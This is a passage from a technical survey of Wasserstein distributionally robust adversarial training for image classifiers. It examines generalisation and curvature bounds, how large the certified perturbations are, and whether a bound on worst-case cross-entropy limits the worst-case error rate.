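The rate is slow because points in a high-dimensional space are far apart. Turning the population into the sample means moving each possible new image onto some training image, so the Wasserstein distance is at least the average distance from a new image to its nearest training image. That average falls very slowly as the training set grows. Real images don't fill all 784 dimensions, which improves the rate. If they varied in only ten dimensions, the factor would be 0.33.

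WRM's usual transport cost causes a further problem because it rules out label changes. If 3s make up 10% of the population but only 9.9% of the sample, no permitted plan can turn the sample distribution into the population distribution, so the distance between them is infinite. Lee and Raginsky avoid this by making the transport cost of changing a label finite.

Sinha and colleagues say that Lee and Raginsky's bounds rely on this slow convergence. This is true only of the part of Lee and Raginsky's paper on domain adaptation, where a model trained on data from one source has to work on data from another. Lee and Raginsky assume that the two sources differ by an unknown transformation of the inputs that doesn't change the labels, and they estimate the distance between the sources from unlabelled samples.

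Their main theorems use covering numbers and shrink as $1/\sqrt n$. One of them limits how far the trained model's worst-case loss can exceed the lowest achievable in the model class. If the loss has slope at most $K$ in the input and the input space has diameter $D_z$, the order-2 version includes the term

$$\frac{48\,K D_z^2}{\varepsilon\sqrt n}.$$

For 60,000 MNIST images, where $D_z=28$, this term is 154 with $K=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, and about 1,540 with $\varepsilon=0.1$. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) criticises an early version of Lee and Raginsky's work because the bound in it becomes infinite as the radius goes to zero. Robust training with a tiny radius is almost the same as ordinary training, so its error bound should approach the bound for ordinary training.

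### Later bounds that avoid the slow rate

Robust training gives a useful bound if, for each function in the model class, the worst-case loss around the training set is at least the average loss on the population. This can hold even when the population lies outside the radius. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) derives such a bound from the gradient penalty that approximates the worst-case loss at small radii. The steepness of the loss determines this penalty and also controls how much the average loss can differ between the sample and the population. With $n$ training examples, a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ is therefore enough, up to a smaller residual term.

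However, this guarantee concerns the ordinary loss on unaltered new data, and the adversary serves only to reduce overfitting. For 60,000 images, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.0041, about the Euclidean size of a change of one grey level in one pixel. Such a bound could explain why a robustly trained network does well on clean images, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks of any practical size.

*Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization* (An and Gao, 2021) covers losses that are Lipschitz or piecewise smooth. A ReLU network with limited weights is Lipschitz, so it can meet this condition. The paper also assumes the data satisfy a transportation-information inequality, which limits how far apart two distributions can be in Wasserstein distance if they are similar in an information-theoretic sense. This is hard to verify for photographs because their distribution is unknown. Birrell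 and Shen (2026) write in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* that An and Gao's bound doesn't shrink to zero as the sample grows if the radius is fixed.

Birrell and Shen also discuss a 2023 result by Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, which removes the residual term but needs more restrictive assumptions on the loss when the radius stays fixed. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extends exact guarantees to general transport costs and non-smooth networks. Of these results, it comes closest to covering the networks people use in practice. But the smallest radius it covers grows with the complexity of the model class, so a network with many parameters still needs a very large sample.

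### A bound for a fixed radius, with its constants

Adversarial robustness requires a radius that stays the same as the dataset grows. Birrell and Shen prove bounds for this case that don't depend on the radius. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and $\beta$ and has a bounded slope in the input, but it doesn't have to be smooth. ReLU networks meet these assumptions if their weights and loss are bounded.

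Their first theorem compares the lowest achievable worst-case loss on the population with the lowest on the sample. The two differ by at most $2D_n$, plus a small term for bad luck. With squared Euclidean cost, $\beta=1$, slopes of at most 1 in both the input and the parameters, and parameters confined to a ball of radius 1, their formula gives

$$D_n\le\frac{24}{\sqrt n}\Big(\sqrt{2\big(C_{\max}/8+1\big)}+\sqrt{2d}\Big),$$

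where $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible transport cost, 784 for MNIST.

For 100,000 parameters, the two terms in the bracket are 14 and 447. With 60,000 images, $D_n$ is at most 45, so the theorem's bound on the error is 90, although the loss can't exceed 1. Reducing this bound to 0.1 would take about 49 billion images. These figures are optimistic because real networks can have slopes much steeper than 1. Chu notes that other complexity bounds for adversarially trained deep networks grow with depth, width and the diameter of the data.

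The adversary accounts for only 14 of the 461 in the bracket. In this theory, robust training needs hardly more data than ordinary training, and covering-number bounds are uninformative for deep networks under either kind of training.

Birrell and Shen's other results cover an adversary who can also reweight the examples, giving more weight to those where the model's loss is highest. These results apply only to classification and include an extra error term for the chance that a class is under-represented in the sample. The rate is still $1/\sqrt n$, up to a logarithmic factor, and the bound still contains the covering number of the network class.

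### Central limit theorems

A central limit theorem could give the approximate size of the random error, which is more useful than a worst-case bound. Kim and Kwon (2026) prove such theorems in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* for a penalised objective like WRM's. The squared Euclidean distance satisfies their conditions on the transport cost. But they allow any classifier, including ones that no neural network can represent, and their loss is 1 minus the probability given to the correct label. The theorems describe the lowest achievable value of the objective, so they don't provide error bars for a trained network.

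In the first of the two versions, the value computed from a sample is normally distributed around its own expected value, with a width that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. That expected value can differ from the population value, so some bias may remain. The second version is centred on the population value, but it requires adding random noise to the inputs. Both versions require an auxiliary function, the optimal potential, to be unique. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes, under conditions on how the data are spread.

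The analysis excludes a hard limit on each perturbation because it can make the robust loss jump between almost identical datasets. Suppose three equally common classes are at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and an adversary can move each point by at most 1, measured as the sum of the changes in the two coordinates. The adversary can move all three classes to the origin, where the learner has to guess, for a loss of 2/3. If the third class starts even slightly farther left, the adversary can no longer make it overlap with the others, and the loss drops to 1/3. A penalty that increases smoothly with distance prevents this jump.

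Kim and Kwon's bound on the trained classifier's population error is proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population, so it again shrinks at the slow rate of $n^{-1/m}$ for data with $m \geq 3$ dimensions. With their constants, the bound exceeds 280,000 for MNIST, although the classification loss can't exceed 1. Because they allow every possible classifier, the bound depends on the number of pixels instead of the number of parameters. For bounded data, they also give a version based on the effective dimension, which may be much lower than the number of pixels.

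### Robust overfitting

These bounds might be loose only because the real gap between training and test data is small. The gap does seem small for WRM on MNIST, where the training-set certificate stayed above the measured test loss under attack even without the error term. Theorem 3 would have allowed the test loss to exceed that certificate by 1.29 or more.

The gap between robustness on training data and on new data is large for harder image datasets. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter used constrained adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with perturbations limited to 8/255 in max-norm. The error under attack on test images fell to about 43% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to about 51% by the end of training, while the error under attack on training images kept falling. Longer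 training can therefore make a network more robust on its training data but less robust on new data, a pattern called robust overfitting.

Covering-number bounds can't detect this overfitting because the architecture, number of parameters and training set are the same at both points in training, which makes the error term the same. Similar upper bounds for robust and ordinary training also don't show that the two generalise almost equally well, since the actual gaps between training and test error can still be very different. Stopping training early, when the error under attack on a separate validation set is lowest, avoids most of the overfitting.

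### Testing on held-out data

Held-out data give a much simpler bound for one fixed network. The covering number was needed because the parameters depended on the same images used in the average. If the network is fixed before anyone looks at the $n'$ held-out examples, their surrogate values are independent draws, and a standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities applies.

To keep the quantities bounded, one can cap the loss at some value $B$. There is no need to search for new worst-case perturbations, because the surrogate of the capped loss is never above the capped surrogate. Let $\bar\phi_i$ be a valid upper bound on the surrogate of example $i$, such as the penalised loss found by ascent plus the correction for stopping early. Then, for a non-negative loss, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

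$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P\big[\min(\ell,B)\big]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1{n'}\sum_{i=1}^{n'}\min(\bar\phi_i,B)+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n'}}.$$

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound. For 10,000 held-out images, 95% confidence and a cap of 5, the last term is 0.06 at every radius. Choosing the best of $k$ combinations of checkpoint and $\gamma$ on the held-out data replaces $1/\delta$ with $k/\delta$, which raises the term to only 0.10 for 200 combinations.

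Using more held-out images doesn't correct the error when gradient ascent misses a maximum, and error rates under attack have the same limitation. If the 2.8% error under PGD in the earlier MNIST example comes from 10,000 test digits, the 95% interval for the error rate on new digits is about 2.5% to 3.1%, but only under the same attack.

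## How large are the perturbations for which the guarantee holds?

WRM's fast inner search, its convergence theorem and the correction for an unfinished ascent all require $\gamma>L/2$. The same condition limits how far the adversary moves each data point, so a valid guarantee may cover only perturbations too small to matter.

### How far a point can move

Let $x_0$ be an input, $x^\star$ its worst-case perturbation under squared Euclidean cost, and $d$ the distance between them. The penalised loss has zero slope at $x^\star$, so $\nabla_x\ell(x^\star)=2\gamma(x^\star-x_0)$, and the gradient there has norm $2\gamma d$. Let $G$ be the gradient norm at $x_0$. Moving a distance $d$ changes the gradient by at most $Ld$, so $2\gamma d\le G+Ld$, and

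$$d\le\frac{G}{2\gamma-L}.$$

The bound also holds if limits on pixel values stop the perturbation early. In the earlier example with loss $z^2/2$ and a data point at 1, both $G$ and $L$ are 1, so the bound is 1/3 at $\gamma=2$ and 1 at $\gamma=1$. These are the exact distances the point moves.

As $\gamma$ approaches the threshold, the bound on how far a point moves grows without limit, and the actual distance can too. At $\gamma=0.55$ the point in the example moves by 10. It moves that far only because the loss curves upward at the full rate $L$ along the whole path. If the real curvature never exceeds 1 but the best provable bound is $L=100$, then $\gamma$ has to be above 50, and a gradient of norm 1 moves the point by less than 1/99. Overestimating $L$ therefore reduces the size of the perturbations for which WRM's guarantees hold.

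Cross-entropy is never negative, which further limits the perturbation. A gradient-descent step of length $G/L$ lowers the loss by at least $G^2/(2L)$, so $G\le\sqrt{2L\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss at $x_0$. At $\gamma=L$, the condition that Sinha and colleagues state, the distance moved, $d$, is therefore at most $\sqrt{2\ell/L}$. The move raises the loss by at most $Gd+Ld^2/2$, which is at most $3\ell$.

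At $\gamma=L$, the worst-case perturbation can at most quadruple an image's loss. Quadrupling the cross-entropy raises the probability of the correct label to the fourth power, so a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.66 at worst. An image keeps its predicted label if the correct label starts with a probability above about 0.84, because the fourth power is then more than 1/2.

For any $\gamma$ above $L/2$, the factor is at most $1/(1-L/(2\gamma))^2$. This upper bound is 121 at $\gamma=0.55L$, but at that $\gamma$ the gradient ascent is slow and the statistical bounds are weaker. A lower $L$ makes the perturbations larger without changing the factor at $\gamma=L$.

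### Bounding the curvature layer by layer

To apply any of this, one needs a number for $L$. The 2020 version of the paper computes one from the weights. Each layer $j$ multiplies its input by a weight matrix $\theta_j$ and then applies a nonlinear unit to the result. Let $\|\theta_j\|$ be the spectral norm, the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Let $s_j$ bound the slope of the unit and $k_j$ bound how fast that slope changes. For the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, these are 1/4 and 1/10. For the ELU both are 1. (The ELU has no second derivative at zero, but its slope still changes at a bounded rate, which is all that $L$ requires, as *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* points out.)

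Proposition 5 combines these constants over the first $l$ layers:

$$A_l=\prod_{j=1}^{l}s_j\|\theta_j\|,\qquad B_l=A_l\sum_{j=1}^{l}\frac{k_j}{s_j^2}\,A_j.$$

$A_l$ bounds how fast the layer's outputs change with the input, and $B_l$ bounds how fast that rate changes. The sum has one term for the curvature of each layer. The stretching before a layer multiplies that layer's term twice, while the stretching after it multiplies the term once. The earlier stretching enters twice because it enlarges both the movement that reaches the layer and the slope that passes through it. Large weights in early layers therefore increase the sum especially strongly.

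Corollary 4 adds the cross-entropy loss. For a network with $N$ layers,

$$L\le\sqrt2\,B_N+A_N^2.$$

(The last term could be half as large. The proof bounds the curvature of cross-entropy, as a function of the network's outputs, by 1, and the true maximum is 1/2.)

If a network has one ELU layer followed by a linear output layer, and both weight matrices have norm 2, then $A_1=2$, $A_2=4$ and $B_2=4\times2=8$, so the bound on $L$ is $8\sqrt2+16\approx27.3$. The table extends the example to deeper networks with ELUs in every layer but the last.

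| Layers | Bound on $L$, all norms 1 | Bound on $L$, all norms 2 | Longest move at $\gamma=L$ for $G=1$, all norms 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 27.3 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 132 | 0.0076 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 573 | 0.0017 |
| 10 | 13.7 | 2.5 million | 0.0000004 |

Each extra layer adds $\sqrt2$ to the bound when the norms are 1, and roughly quadruples it when they are 2. Sigmoids would lower the two-layer figure from 27.3 to 2.1, but their slope of at most 1/4 also flattens the network's outputs, so the network would need larger weights to separate the classes.

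Multiplying norms assumes that every layer stretches the same direction the most. Suppose the first matrix in the two-layer network multiplies the two inputs by 2 and 0.1, and the second multiplies the two hidden values by 0.1 and 2. Both norms are 2, so the bound is still 27.3. But neither input can change an output at a rate above 0.2, and the curvature of the loss never exceeds 0.42. The bound is 65 times too high, and so is the smallest $\gamma$ it permits.

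### A run that obeys the bound

Sinha and colleagues satisfied the bound in an experiment on Stanford Dogs, which contains photographs of 120 breeds. They took ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier already trained on the large ImageNet dataset, and kept its weights fixed. The network turned each of 2,000 training photographs into 100,352 features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They then trained a small classifier on these features, using one convolutional layer, ELU activations and a linear output layer. The adversary could alter only the features, not the pixels.

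The layer-wise bound for this classifier was 822.5, and they set $\gamma$ to 100,000. A gradient of norm 1 then allows a move of at most

$$\frac{1}{200{,}000-822.5}\approx0.000005.$$

Photographs with steeper gradients can move farther, but the limit on $G$ also limits these moves. A photograph with a loss of 4.79, which corresponds to giving all 120 breeds equal probability, could move by at most 0.00045 in the whole feature space. By the formula above, the perturbation can't raise any photograph's loss by more than 0.83%, so WRM was minimising almost the same quantity as ordinary training.

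The limit on the perturbations is small partly because the chosen $\gamma$ was 122 times the bound. At the bound, $\gamma=822.5$, the limit would have been about 240 times higher, but still only 0.0012 for a gradient of norm 1.

A guarantee for features carries over to pixels only with a bound on how fast the fixed ResNet's features change as the pixels change. Sinha and colleagues report that their curvature bound is vacuous for the complete ResNet, even when smooth units replace its ReLUs. When they later trained the whole network against altered pixels, they used $\gamma=1$ and had no guarantee that the ascent would find the worst case.

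### Obeying the bound on MNIST

In Appendix A.6 of the 2020 version, Sinha and colleagues tried to train networks on the pixels of MNIST digits with $\gamma$ above the bound from Corollary 4. They also wanted an error rate below 10% on clean digits and a noticeable difference from ordinary training. To lower the bound, they trained some networks with a penalty on large weights, which was heavier for the early layers. The table gives error rates on test digits. The attack is PGD with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel.

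| Weight penalty on early layers | Curvature bound | WRM, $\gamma$ above bound: clean | Ordinary training: attacked | WRM, $\gamma$ above bound: attacked | WRM, $\gamma=1$: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,970,000 | 1.5% | 96.5% | 96.6% | 11.2% |
| 0.05 | 7,750 | 4.8% | 31.8% | 32.9% | 18.3% |
| 0.1 | 4,760 | 6.0% | 35.3% | 34.9% | 22.5% |
| 0.5 | 804 | 11.5% | 43.3% | 43.6% | 36.4% |

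In every row, WRM with $\gamma$ above the bound does about as well under attack as ordinary training. Sinha and colleagues explain that the perturbed training digits are then essentially the same as the originals. This matches the formulas above, by which a digit with a loss of 1 can move by at most 0.001 when $\gamma$ equals a curvature bound of 1.97 million. That is equivalent to changing a single pixel by a quarter of one grey level.

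At $\gamma=1$ and without a weight penalty, WRM cuts the error under attack from 96.5% to 11.2%. But the curvature bound for that network is 1.23 million, so $\gamma$ is more than 600,000 times too small for the proofs to apply.

Sinha and colleagues write that the most heavily penalised networks achieve appreciable robustness at large $\gamma$, although their clean accuracy is poor. This robustness comes from the weight penalty, since ordinary training with the same penalty gives 43.3% against WRM's 43.6%. Smaller weights make the loss less sensitive to the pixels, whether or not the training digits are perturbed.

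The certificate is also uninformative at the size of the attack. It is at least $\gamma\rho$, and in the provably tractable regime $\gamma$ is above half the curvature bound $L$. The certificate can therefore be below 2.30, the loss from giving all ten digits equal probability, only if the distance $\sqrt\rho$ is below $\sqrt{4.6/L}$. This limit is 0.0015 for the network without a weight penalty and 0.076 for the most heavily penalised one. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.05 moves an image a Euclidean distance of 1.4.

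Sinha and colleagues conclude that they could not easily find a setting that met all three aims. They tried one architecture and one way of lowering the bound, so the result doesn't show that the aims are incompatible.

### Curvature near real images

The layer-wise bound may be far above the curvature near real images, and Sinha and colleagues' results on their main MNIST network support this. They set $\gamma$ to 0.37, which is 0.04 times the average image norm of 9.21. They call this run unprincipled, yet the penalised loss was strongly concave at 98% of the training images, so the upward curvature at those images was below 0.74. The layer-wise bounds for the networks without a weight penalty in Appendix A.6 all exceed a million.

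A larger $\gamma$ makes the perturbations smaller. At $\gamma=0.37$, a gradient of norm 1 moves an image by about 1.4 if the loss is nearly linear, while at $\gamma=1{,}000{,}000$ the same gradient moves it by 0.0000005.

However, 2% of the training set is 1,200 images. When Sinha and colleagues halved $\gamma$ to 0.18, the penalised loss was no longer strongly concave for over 10% of the data, and they acknowledge that the guarantees fail there. One could repair a certificate by assigning the highest possible loss to every image that fails the check. If the loss is capped at 5, this adds at most 0.1 to the certificate when 2% of images fail, but it could add 0.5 or more when over 10% do. The repair also assumes that the guarantee holds for the remaining images, and as shown earlier, a check at the image alone can't establish that.

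### How much of the gap is real

Layer-wise bounds on a network's slope can be loose. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the product of the layers' norms arguably the most popular slope bound for large networks, but warns that it can be overly conservative. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives an example in which the product is 727 and the largest slope measured on data is 19.3. Corollary 4 uses the square of the slope bound, so a bound 38 times too large would make that term about 1,400 times too large.

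The measured value can also underestimate the true maximum, because an adversary may find steeper places than a sample of images does. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) treats slopes found near the data as a lower bound on the true constant and the product of norms as an upper bound. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that estimates extrapolated from sampled slopes scale well and are often close to the true local value, but give no formal certificate.

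*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* compares a layer-wise bound on the curvature of the network's outputs with the largest curvature measured on MNIST test images. The gap between the two also widens with depth when the network is trained without any control of curvature.

A provable local bound would settle the question, but such bounds have so far closed only part of the gap. For two-layer sigmoid networks, the same paper recomputed the curvature bound within a region around each image, which raised the average distance over which it could certify a prediction from 0.50 to 0.58. For deeper networks, the straightforward version of the local calculation gave no significant improvement.

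*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* had more success by fixing one of the two points being compared at the image, as described earlier. It illustrates this with $\tanh x$, whose steepest slope is 1, while the average slope between $x=2$ and any other point is below 0.59. For fully connected MNIST networks of several depths, the average of these bounds over the test set was well below the global bound. A bound of this kind can replace $L$ in the bound on $d$, which needs only the change in gradient between the image and its worst-case perturbation. However, replacing $L$ this way doesn't ensure that gradient ascent reaches that perturbation.

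### Training for low curvature

*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* instead uses the curvature penalty described earlier to make the real curvature small enough for a layer-wise bound to be useful. It then solves a penalised problem like WRM's to search for the worst perturbation of Euclidean norm at most 0.5, and checks whether the solution is provably the worst.

| Sigmoid layers | Solved, ordinary training | Solved, curvature penalty | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, curvature penalty |
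|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.05% | 100% | 98.77% | 98.30% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 98.52% | 97.60% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 98.22% | 95.24% |

This is the best evidence that a Lagrangian penalty can provably find perturbations of a meaningful size. A distance of 0.5 is ten times the distance that the bound of 804 in Appendix A.6 would allow at $\gamma=L$ for a digit with a loss of 1. Accuracy falls slightly for two layers and falls more as depth increases.

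The adversary in this experiment minimises the difference between the output for the correct label and the output for one rival label, rather than maximising cross-entropy. That difference can be negative, so the argument that ties a steep gradient to a high loss doesn't apply. It can also be both steep and almost linear, which allows long moves at a modest penalty. Cross-entropy is nearly flat where the network is confidently right and steep where it is confidently wrong, so it has to curve in between. The result therefore doesn't transfer directly to WRM with cross-entropy.

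Accuracy can fall much more on harder images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, training with a curvature penalty lowered the clean accuracy of a convolutional network from 79.95% to 61.15%. The accuracy of a six-layer fully connected network barely changed (61.89% before, 62.1% after), but even without the penalty it was only about as accurate as the penalised convolutional network.

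Adversarial training may itself reduce the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, according to 2019 experiments cited in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020). The provable bounds can still be large, since *Second-Order Provable Defenses* found high curvature in its PGD-trained networks too. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) controls the slope and curvature of each layer and reports greater robustness to adversarial examples, but its bound still contains a product of the layers' slopes.

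In *The Curvature Rate λ*, Poschl (2025) proposes a different measure, based on how quickly the derivatives of the network's output grow with their order. Penalising it made the networks flatter with respect to their inputs, with accuracy similar to that of sharpness-aware minimisation, an established method that seeks flat regions of parameter space. The experiments cover only MNIST and Two Moons, a two-dimensional toy problem. The growth rate also isn't an upper bound on $L$, so we can't use it to determine which values of $\gamma$ are safe.

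### Smooth units in larger networks

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, tested how smooth activation functions, which Sinha and colleagues recommend, affect constrained adversarial training. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, allowing changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Robust accuracy was 51.37% with ReLUs and 43.11% with ELUs, the lowest of the nine activation functions they compared.

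Some smooth units did better than ReLUs. The softplus, $\log(1+e^{az})/a$, approaches a ReLU as $a$ grows, and its second derivative peaks at $a/4$. When that peak was 7, the softplus reached 54.57%. Across three families of units, robustness was highest when the peak was between 4 and 10. Yu and colleagues found the same range on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and with a larger network.

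They trained each setting only once. The peak can't be the whole explanation, because GELU, another smooth unit, has a peak of 0.80 and reached 51.69%, far above ELU, whose peak is 1. Their proposed mechanism also concerns the curvature of the loss in the parameters, which they measured on networks trained without an adversary. None of these experiments tests whether gradient ascent finds the worst perturbation.

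The experiments do show a conflict between measured robustness and WRM's guarantee. The ELU and the softplus both have slopes of at most 1, so with the same weights, a softplus whose second derivative peaks at 7 makes the $B_N$ term in Corollary 4 seven times as large as an ELU does. A network with the softplus, which performed better, would then need a larger $\gamma$ to stay in the provably tractable regime, and that would shrink the perturbations further.

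## Does a bound on worst-case loss limit worst-case errors?

WRM's certificate bounds the average cross-entropy, but people who use a classifier usually care more about how often it is wrong. A bound on the loss does imply a bound on errors. When a network misclassifies an input, some wrong label has at least as high a probability as the correct one. The correct label's probability is then at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least $\log2\approx0.693$. Dividing the loss by 0.693 therefore gives at least 1 on every error and at least 0 everywhere else. Averaging over any distribution within the radius gives

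$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}P(\text{error})\;\le\;\frac{1}{\log2}\Big(\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)\Big).$$

A certified loss of 0.07 limits the worst-case error rate to about 10%, and a certified loss of 0.35 limits it to about 50%. At 0.693 or above, the bound is at least 100% and therefore uninformative. For example, a network that gives ten labels equal probability has a loss of 2.30, which gives an error bound of 332%.

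The conversion is exact only if every error has a loss of 0.693 and every correct prediction has a loss of zero. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 95% of images and is wrong on the rest, with a loss of 3 on each. Its average loss is 0.16, so even without an adversary the bound on its error rate is 23%, although the actual rate is 5%.

Capping the loss at $\log2$ removes most of this slack, because the capped loss is still $\log2$ on every error. With this cap, the earlier bound for held-out data becomes

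$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}P(\text{error})\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\rho}{\log2}+\frac1{n'}\sum_{i=1}^{n'}\min\Big(\frac{\bar\phi_i}{\log2},1\Big)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n'}}.$$

Each image now counts as at most one error. In the example, the 23% falls to 6.4%, and the last term adds 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 images at 95% confidence.

The cap does not reduce the term $\gamma\rho/\log2$. In the provably tractable regime, this term alone exceeds 1 unless the distance $\sqrt\rho$ is below $\sqrt{1.39/L}$, about half the limit given earlier for a useful bound on the loss. With the layer-wise curvature bounds for MNIST, the certificate therefore gives no limit on errors under changes of 0.05 per pixel.

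### Ranking classifiers by their worst-case loss

Training also uses the loss to choose between classifiers. Even when the worst-case loss is computed exactly, minimizing it can select the classifier that makes more errors. Suppose classifier A gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on every image, for a loss of 0.51. Classifier B gives the correct label 0.99 on 80% of images, but only 0.3 on the other 20%, which it misclassifies. B's average loss is 0.25, so minimizing cross-entropy selects B, although A makes no errors.

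Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that almost every loss has this problem. The zero-one loss is 1 on an error and 0 on a correct prediction, so its worst-case average is the worst-case error rate. Their Theorem 1 considers losses that rank classifiers by worst-case average exactly as the zero-one loss does, for every finite dataset, every positive radius and every pair of classifiers. The only such losses have the form

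$$\ell=b_y+a\cdot(\text{zero-one loss}),\qquad a>0,$$

where the offset $b_y$ may depend on the correct label $y$ but not on the network's output.

The proof uses comparisons like the one between A and B. If two correct predictions can have different losses, a classifier can offset the loss from a few errors with very confident correct predictions elsewhere. To extend this to an adversary, the proof places the data points so far apart that the adversary's budget can hardly change the outcome. The adversary therefore doesn't cause the mismatch between loss and errors, which already exists in ordinary training.

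WRM can't use the losses that pass this test. These losses jump at the decision boundary, so they have no finite curvature bound $L$, and they are flat on either side, so gradient ascent has no slope to follow.

Theorem 2 shows that a classifier with lower worst-case loss than another can have a worst-case error rate arbitrarily close to 100%, even when the other has no worst-case errors on the same dataset. This can happen at any positive radius, for cross-entropy and several other common losses.

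An example with two labels and 100 data points shows how this happens. The first classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.50025 everywhere, so it is always barely right and its loss is 0.6926. The second gives the correct label a probability slightly below 1/2 around 99 of the points, where its loss is 0.6932, and almost 1 around the last point, where its loss is almost 0. The second classifier has a lower average loss, 0.686, but is wrong on 99% of the data.

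These are also the worst-case values if each point's scores are constant everywhere the adversary can move it. Because the budget is an average, the adversary can always move a little of the probability farther, but this needn't change the ranking. If each point's scores stay constant out to $20\sqrt\rho$, at most 1/400 of the probability can leave those regions, which raises the second classifier's loss to at most 0.688.

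The $\log2$ conversion limits such reversals. If a robust classifier has a worst-case loss of 0.1, any classifier with a lower worst-case loss has a worst-case error rate below 14.4%. A reversal as extreme as the one above can occur only at losses near 0.69 or higher, where the bound on errors is uninformative.

### Does this happen with trained networks?

Both theorems allow any measurable function as a classifier and any finite dataset. A single contrived example is enough to prove them, so they don't show how often training on cross-entropy picks the less robust of two realistic networks.

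Le and colleagues looked for examples among trained networks by comparing a ResNet-18 with eight other CIFAR-10 classifiers. They searched for harmful perturbations to each network, then maximised the error rate and the cross-entropy separately over the same candidates. On the full test set, one of the eight had higher measured robust accuracy than the ResNet-18 but also higher measured worst-case cross-entropy, at Wasserstein orders 1, 2 and infinity. The search gives only lower bounds on the worst-case error rate and cross-entropy, so the true values could rank differently.

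They also produced a total reversal for each of the eight pairs, but only by using a single hand-picked image as the whole dataset. In each pair, one network misclassified the unaltered image but had a lower cross-entropy than the other, which classified the image and all of its candidate perturbations correctly. This can easily happen with ten labels. For example, a network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.45 and a wrong one 0.5 misclassifies the image with a loss of 0.80, while a network that gives the correct label 0.3 and no other label more than 0.2 classifies it correctly with a loss of 1.20. The images show that trained networks can disagree in this way, but they aren't evidence that such disagreement is common.

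*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) gives a more favourable result for classifiers whose worst-case loss is close to the lowest achievable. Under certain conditions, their worst-case error rate is also close to the lowest achievable. For convex losses, such as the two-class form of cross-entropy, the bound depends on the data distribution and requires that driving the worst-case loss to its minimum on that distribution also drives the worst-case error to its minimum. The result doesn't help to rank two networks that are both far from the optimum.

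### How an adversary spends an average budget

To bound errors directly, one can put the zero-one loss into the duality formula. Let $d_i$ be the transport cost of moving data point $i$ to the nearest misclassified input, with $d_i=0$ if the network already gets it wrong. An adversary gains 1 by causing an error and pays $\gamma d_i$ for it, so the surrogate is $\max(0,1-\gamma d_i)$ and

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}P(\text{error})=\inf_{\gamma>0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,1-\gamma d_i)\Big\}.$$

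*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) uses this formula, counting inputs exactly on the decision boundary as errors. It shows that for a finite dataset the adversary's problem is a fractional knapsack problem, which a greedy rule solves. The adversary takes the points in order of $d_i$, pushes each just over the boundary, and stops when the budget runs out, moving only part of the last point's probability.

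Suppose ten images have squared distances to the nearest error of 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 4, 9, 9, 16 and 16. If the adversary can move each image a squared distance of at most 1, three images are misclassified, or 30%. If only the average squared distance is limited to 1, the adversary can distribute a total of 10 among the images. The first image is already wrong and doesn't need to move. Moving the next four uses 7.5, and the remaining 2.5 is enough to move 62.5% of the sixth image's probability mass. The error rate is then about 56%, and the formula gives the same value at $\gamma=1/4$.

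With an order-1 budget, which limits the average distance to 1, the adversary reaches 70%.

Only the distances $d_i$ are hard to compute. A search can overestimate them, so the resulting error rate is a lower bound on the worst case. With a proven lower bound on each $d_i$, the same formula gives a certified upper bound on the worst-case error rate.

The greedy rule implies that the worst-case error rate is at most $r$ exactly when pushing the nearest share $r$ of the data over the boundary would use at least the whole budget, so distances for the remaining data don't matter. For linear classifiers with two labels, Ho-Nguyen and Wright turn this into a training problem with a ramp loss, which is 1 on every error and falls linearly to 0 as the margin grows. The problem is nonconvex, but standard descent methods appeared to find the global minimum in their experiments.

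### Measured accuracy under average budgets

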